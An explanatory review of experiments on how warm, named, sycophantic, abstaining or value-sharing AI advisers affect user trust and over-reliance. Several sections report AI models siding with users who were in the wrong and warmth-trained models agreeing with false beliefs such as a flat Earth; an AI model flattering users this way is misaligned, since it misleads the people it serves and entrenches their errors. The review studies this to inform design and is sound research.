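In the repeated conversations, Jones and colleagues changed how often the adviser was right, which mainly affects how competent it seems rather than how caring or honest. In the American surveys, functionality trust had the larger total effect on intention, but the surveys could not show whether either kind of trust was a cause. To test this, an experimenter has to make an AI seem more caring or honest without changing its advice or how competent it seems. This is hard because a kinder answer may also sound more confident, and an AI that flatters people usually gives them different advice.

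### A warm chatbot with a search button

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test later but are better known for it. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button that opened Google results, or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

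Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers generated neutral answers and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Participants rated the warm chatbot's answers at 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral chatbot's at 4.78. The difference was modest because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. The rating combined four items on whether the answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. No item measured whether participants thought the chatbot had the user's interests at heart or knew the subject, so making the chatbot warmer may have affected perceived benevolence, perceived competence or both.

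At the end of the study, participants rated the reliability, dependability, trustworthiness and integrity of AI chatbots in general. Yazan and colleagues treat these ratings as a tendency to trust that participants brought to the study, so they did not test whether warmth raised trust. The table gives the main results as odds ratios, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Agreeing with a right answer | Agreeing with a wrong answer |
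|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 (p = 0.06) | 2.1 (p = 0.03) |
| Trust in chatbots, per standard deviation | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot, per standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.15 |

By the model's estimate, warmth raised an otherwise average participant's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from about 35% to 53%, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

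The researchers conclude that warmth matters when the chatbot is wrong, because only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant. But the two odds ratios are almost the same, so there is no real evidence that warmth worked differently for right and wrong answers. Warmth may have made people more willing to accept any answer, which would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. Even this is uncertain, since the effect across all questions was not significant (p = 0.08). The analysis also adjusts for ratings that participants gave after each answer, such as their confidence. If warmth influenced those ratings, the adjustment could distort its estimated effect.

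Warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some participants who rejected the chatbot's answer probably chose another wrong one.

### Who checked the answers

Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. 82 participants visited at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. Warmth had no significant effect on checking, but trust had a large one. Each additional standard deviation of trust divided the odds of visiting an ordinary website by about 15 and the odds of consulting another AI tool by about 3, but multiplied the odds of asking the same chatbot another question by 2.7.

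The figure of 15 applies to people who are otherwise equally inclined to check. Because people differed so much in that inclination, the figure for the whole sample is only a little over 2, by a standard approximation.

These results support the idea that people who trust an AI check it less. They do not show that less checking led to more mistakes, because people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, a Wikipedia list supports the chatbot's wrong answer about which country has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but their advantage was no larger on the questions where they consulted those tools most. They may have been better at this kind of task.

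Trust had no clear effect on overall accuracy. The chatbot was right half the time, and trust helped people in those cases but hurt them when the chatbot was wrong.

Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. The best predictor of agreement was whether participants thought a question was hard for the chatbot, which is a belief about its competence at a particular task. When they rated a question as hard for it, they were less likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. Since people gave this rating after answering, some may have used it to justify a decision they had already made.

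Only seven people mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them gave it as a reason for distrust. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth works subconsciously. It may, but people would also rarely mention it if it had little effect.

### A robo-adviser called Alex

Giving the AI a name was a simpler change and had a clearer effect in an experiment by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky. They asked 298 people to imagine receiving investment advice from their partner, a robo-adviser or a robo-adviser called Alex (Dolan, 2026, *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*). Participants were about as willing to follow advice from Alex as from their partner, and more willing to follow either than the unnamed robo-adviser.

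Participants also trusted Alex more than the unnamed program. Affective trust, which includes the feeling that an adviser cares, accounted for more of the difference in willingness than confidence in the adviser's skill did. This is some evidence that perceived benevolence increases acceptance. But the researchers randomized only the name, so people who liked the advice may have rated the adviser highly on everything. The money was also imaginary, and no choice was wrong, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

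### An AI that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a stronger way to make an AI seem well-meaning, but it also changes the advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In conflicts where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time on average.

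The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute, such as a family conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants did not know that the community had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI had instructions to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite.

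Participants rated the AI on moral trust (such as having integrity and goodwill) and performance trust (such as being capable and dependable). The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Effect of sycophancy, in points | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
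|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' behaviour was consistent with their ratings. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

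Sycophancy raised performance trust by about as much as moral trust, so it did not affect only perceived benevolence and integrity. People may have concluded that an AI that agreed with them must also be good at its job. It is also unclear whether participants accepted the AI's view because they trusted it, or trusted it because it told them they were right.

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of the user with one that condemned the user, so the results do not show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. They did not include a neutral AI because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

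### The same reply from a person or an AI

The second experiment also led half of the participants to believe that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although the replies were identical and all came from AI. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, performance trust by 0.56 and the likelihood of returning to the adviser by 0.67. It had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, whether they wanted to repair the relationship, or how much the sycophantic reply influenced them.

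This comparison comes closer than the others to changing beliefs about character while keeping the advice constant. It also changed beliefs about competence, but only about half as much. The result suggests that moral trust may make people more willing to use an adviser again without making them more likely to accept its advice.

Other explanations are possible. People may want to return to a human adviser for company, whatever they think of the person's integrity. They may see an AI as less caring but more objective, and these beliefs could have opposite effects on acceptance. Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were more influenced by sycophancy, but the researchers measured this belief and did not manipulate it.

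In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. Tone had no significant effect on participants' judgement of the dispute. According to the 2025 preprint, a friendly tone raised moral trust when the reply disapproved of the user but not when it approved. Someone who has just been told they are right may need no further sign of goodwill. Yazan and colleagues' finding that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers therefore needs confirmation, ideally in a larger study that also measures perceived benevolence and competence.

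### Models trained to be warm

Yazan and colleagues kept the chatbot's error rate at 50% whatever its style. In a real product, making a model warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 model responses from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same meaning, and trained the five models on the rewrites. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

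The researchers then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models made more errors on all four tests, especially when the user's message was emotional or included a false belief.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
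|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who was feeling down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathized and agreed.

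The paper's abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is larger than most of these averages. The averages are a better guide to the typical effect.

The extra errors do not seem to come from retraining in general. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy ranged from 3 points worse than the original to 13 points better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model, which did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

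The experiment did not measure users' trust or whether they accepted the errors. It also does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy, because developers could train a model on examples of kind but honest disagreement.

### How one trait can raise both use and errors

The number of wrong answers a person accepts from an AI is

questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers accepted

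Sycophancy made people more willing to return to the AI, warmth training raised models' error rates, and a warm style may have made people agree more with wrong answers. A warm or sycophantic manner might therefore raise all three. This invented example assumes that each rises by 20% to 35%.

| | Neutral AI | Warm AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked in a month | 100 | 120 |
| Share answered wrongly | 20% | 27% |
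| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 19 |

The total nearly doubles. No experiment has measured all three factors with the same AI. The increase in use is the least certain of the three, because Cheng and colleagues only asked people whether they would use the AI again.

Users may also have trouble noticing the additional errors. A sycophantic AI is most likely to be wrong when the user already has a false belief, so she cannot find the mistake by comparing the answer with her own opinion. Measures of over-reliance that count only changed answers would also exclude such errors, even though a better AI would have corrected her.

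Developers have some reason to leave sycophancy in place. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and companies use such ratings to train their models. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that its Claude models should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage excessive reliance that is against the user's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

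This describes what Anthropic wants and is not evidence of how its models behave. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis in which Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures cannot be compared with the 51% in Cheng and colleagues' tests, because those tests covered only disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

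### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI can seem honest by admitting that it should not answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance that compared an AI that advised on every decision with one that sometimes abstained. Participants knew that the second AI advised selectively, but the researchers chose at random when it would abstain, so its advice was no better than the other AI's. Participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

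Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. The self-rated experts also became less receptive over successive decisions when the AI always advised, and abstention reduced this decline.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, not to perceived honesty. People who are confident in their own judgement tire of reconciling it with each recommendation, so they benefit from fewer recommendations. Less confident people want the help and have to manage alone when the AI gives none. The researchers cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using an AI's recommendations because weighing them took too much effort.

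Abstention probably affects more than perceived integrity. An AI that sometimes abstains may seem more honest about its limits and also more likely to be right when it does answer. Neither impression would have been justified in this experiment, because the abstentions were random.

All the advice in the study was sound, so the higher acceptance among self-rated experts meant less under-reliance. With poor advice, the same change would have meant more over-reliance. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which an AI's expressions of doubt about its answers, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced over-reliance. Admitting doubt about an answer can therefore make people more cautious about it, while a general reputation for honesty might make them less cautious about the AI's other answers.

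### An adviser that shares the user's reasons

An AI may also seem to have integrity because it shares a person's principles. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes a November 2026 experiment that varied whether an AI adviser seemed to share participants' principles. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

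Suppose someone who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One adviser recommends family time because being present is how you care for children. This advice matches both the decision her values favour and her reasons. A second recommends family time because it leaves her free for a bigger job offer later, which matches only the decision. A third recommends the promotion because the money will help her care for her family, which matches only her reasons.

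When choosing which adviser to ask, participants picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and the decision about 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time. The most popular adviser therefore recommended the opposite of what people's values favoured, which seems to conflict with the preference for sycophantic AI. But none of these advisers condemned the user, and people seeking advice before a decision may want to hear the case for the other option.

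The preference may therefore have more to do with a new perspective than with integrity. An adviser that finds an unexpected argument based on someone's own values may also seem more intelligent, so the design does not separate integrity from competence. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the other option.

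The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons, relative to the one that shared only their reasons, but no adviser was consistently preferred. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf. Participants chose only which adviser to use, so the study does not show whether shared values would make them accept wrong advice. It does suggest that people who are happy to hear an AI's opinion may still be unwilling to let it act for them. Letting it act would make them more vulnerable to its mistakes.
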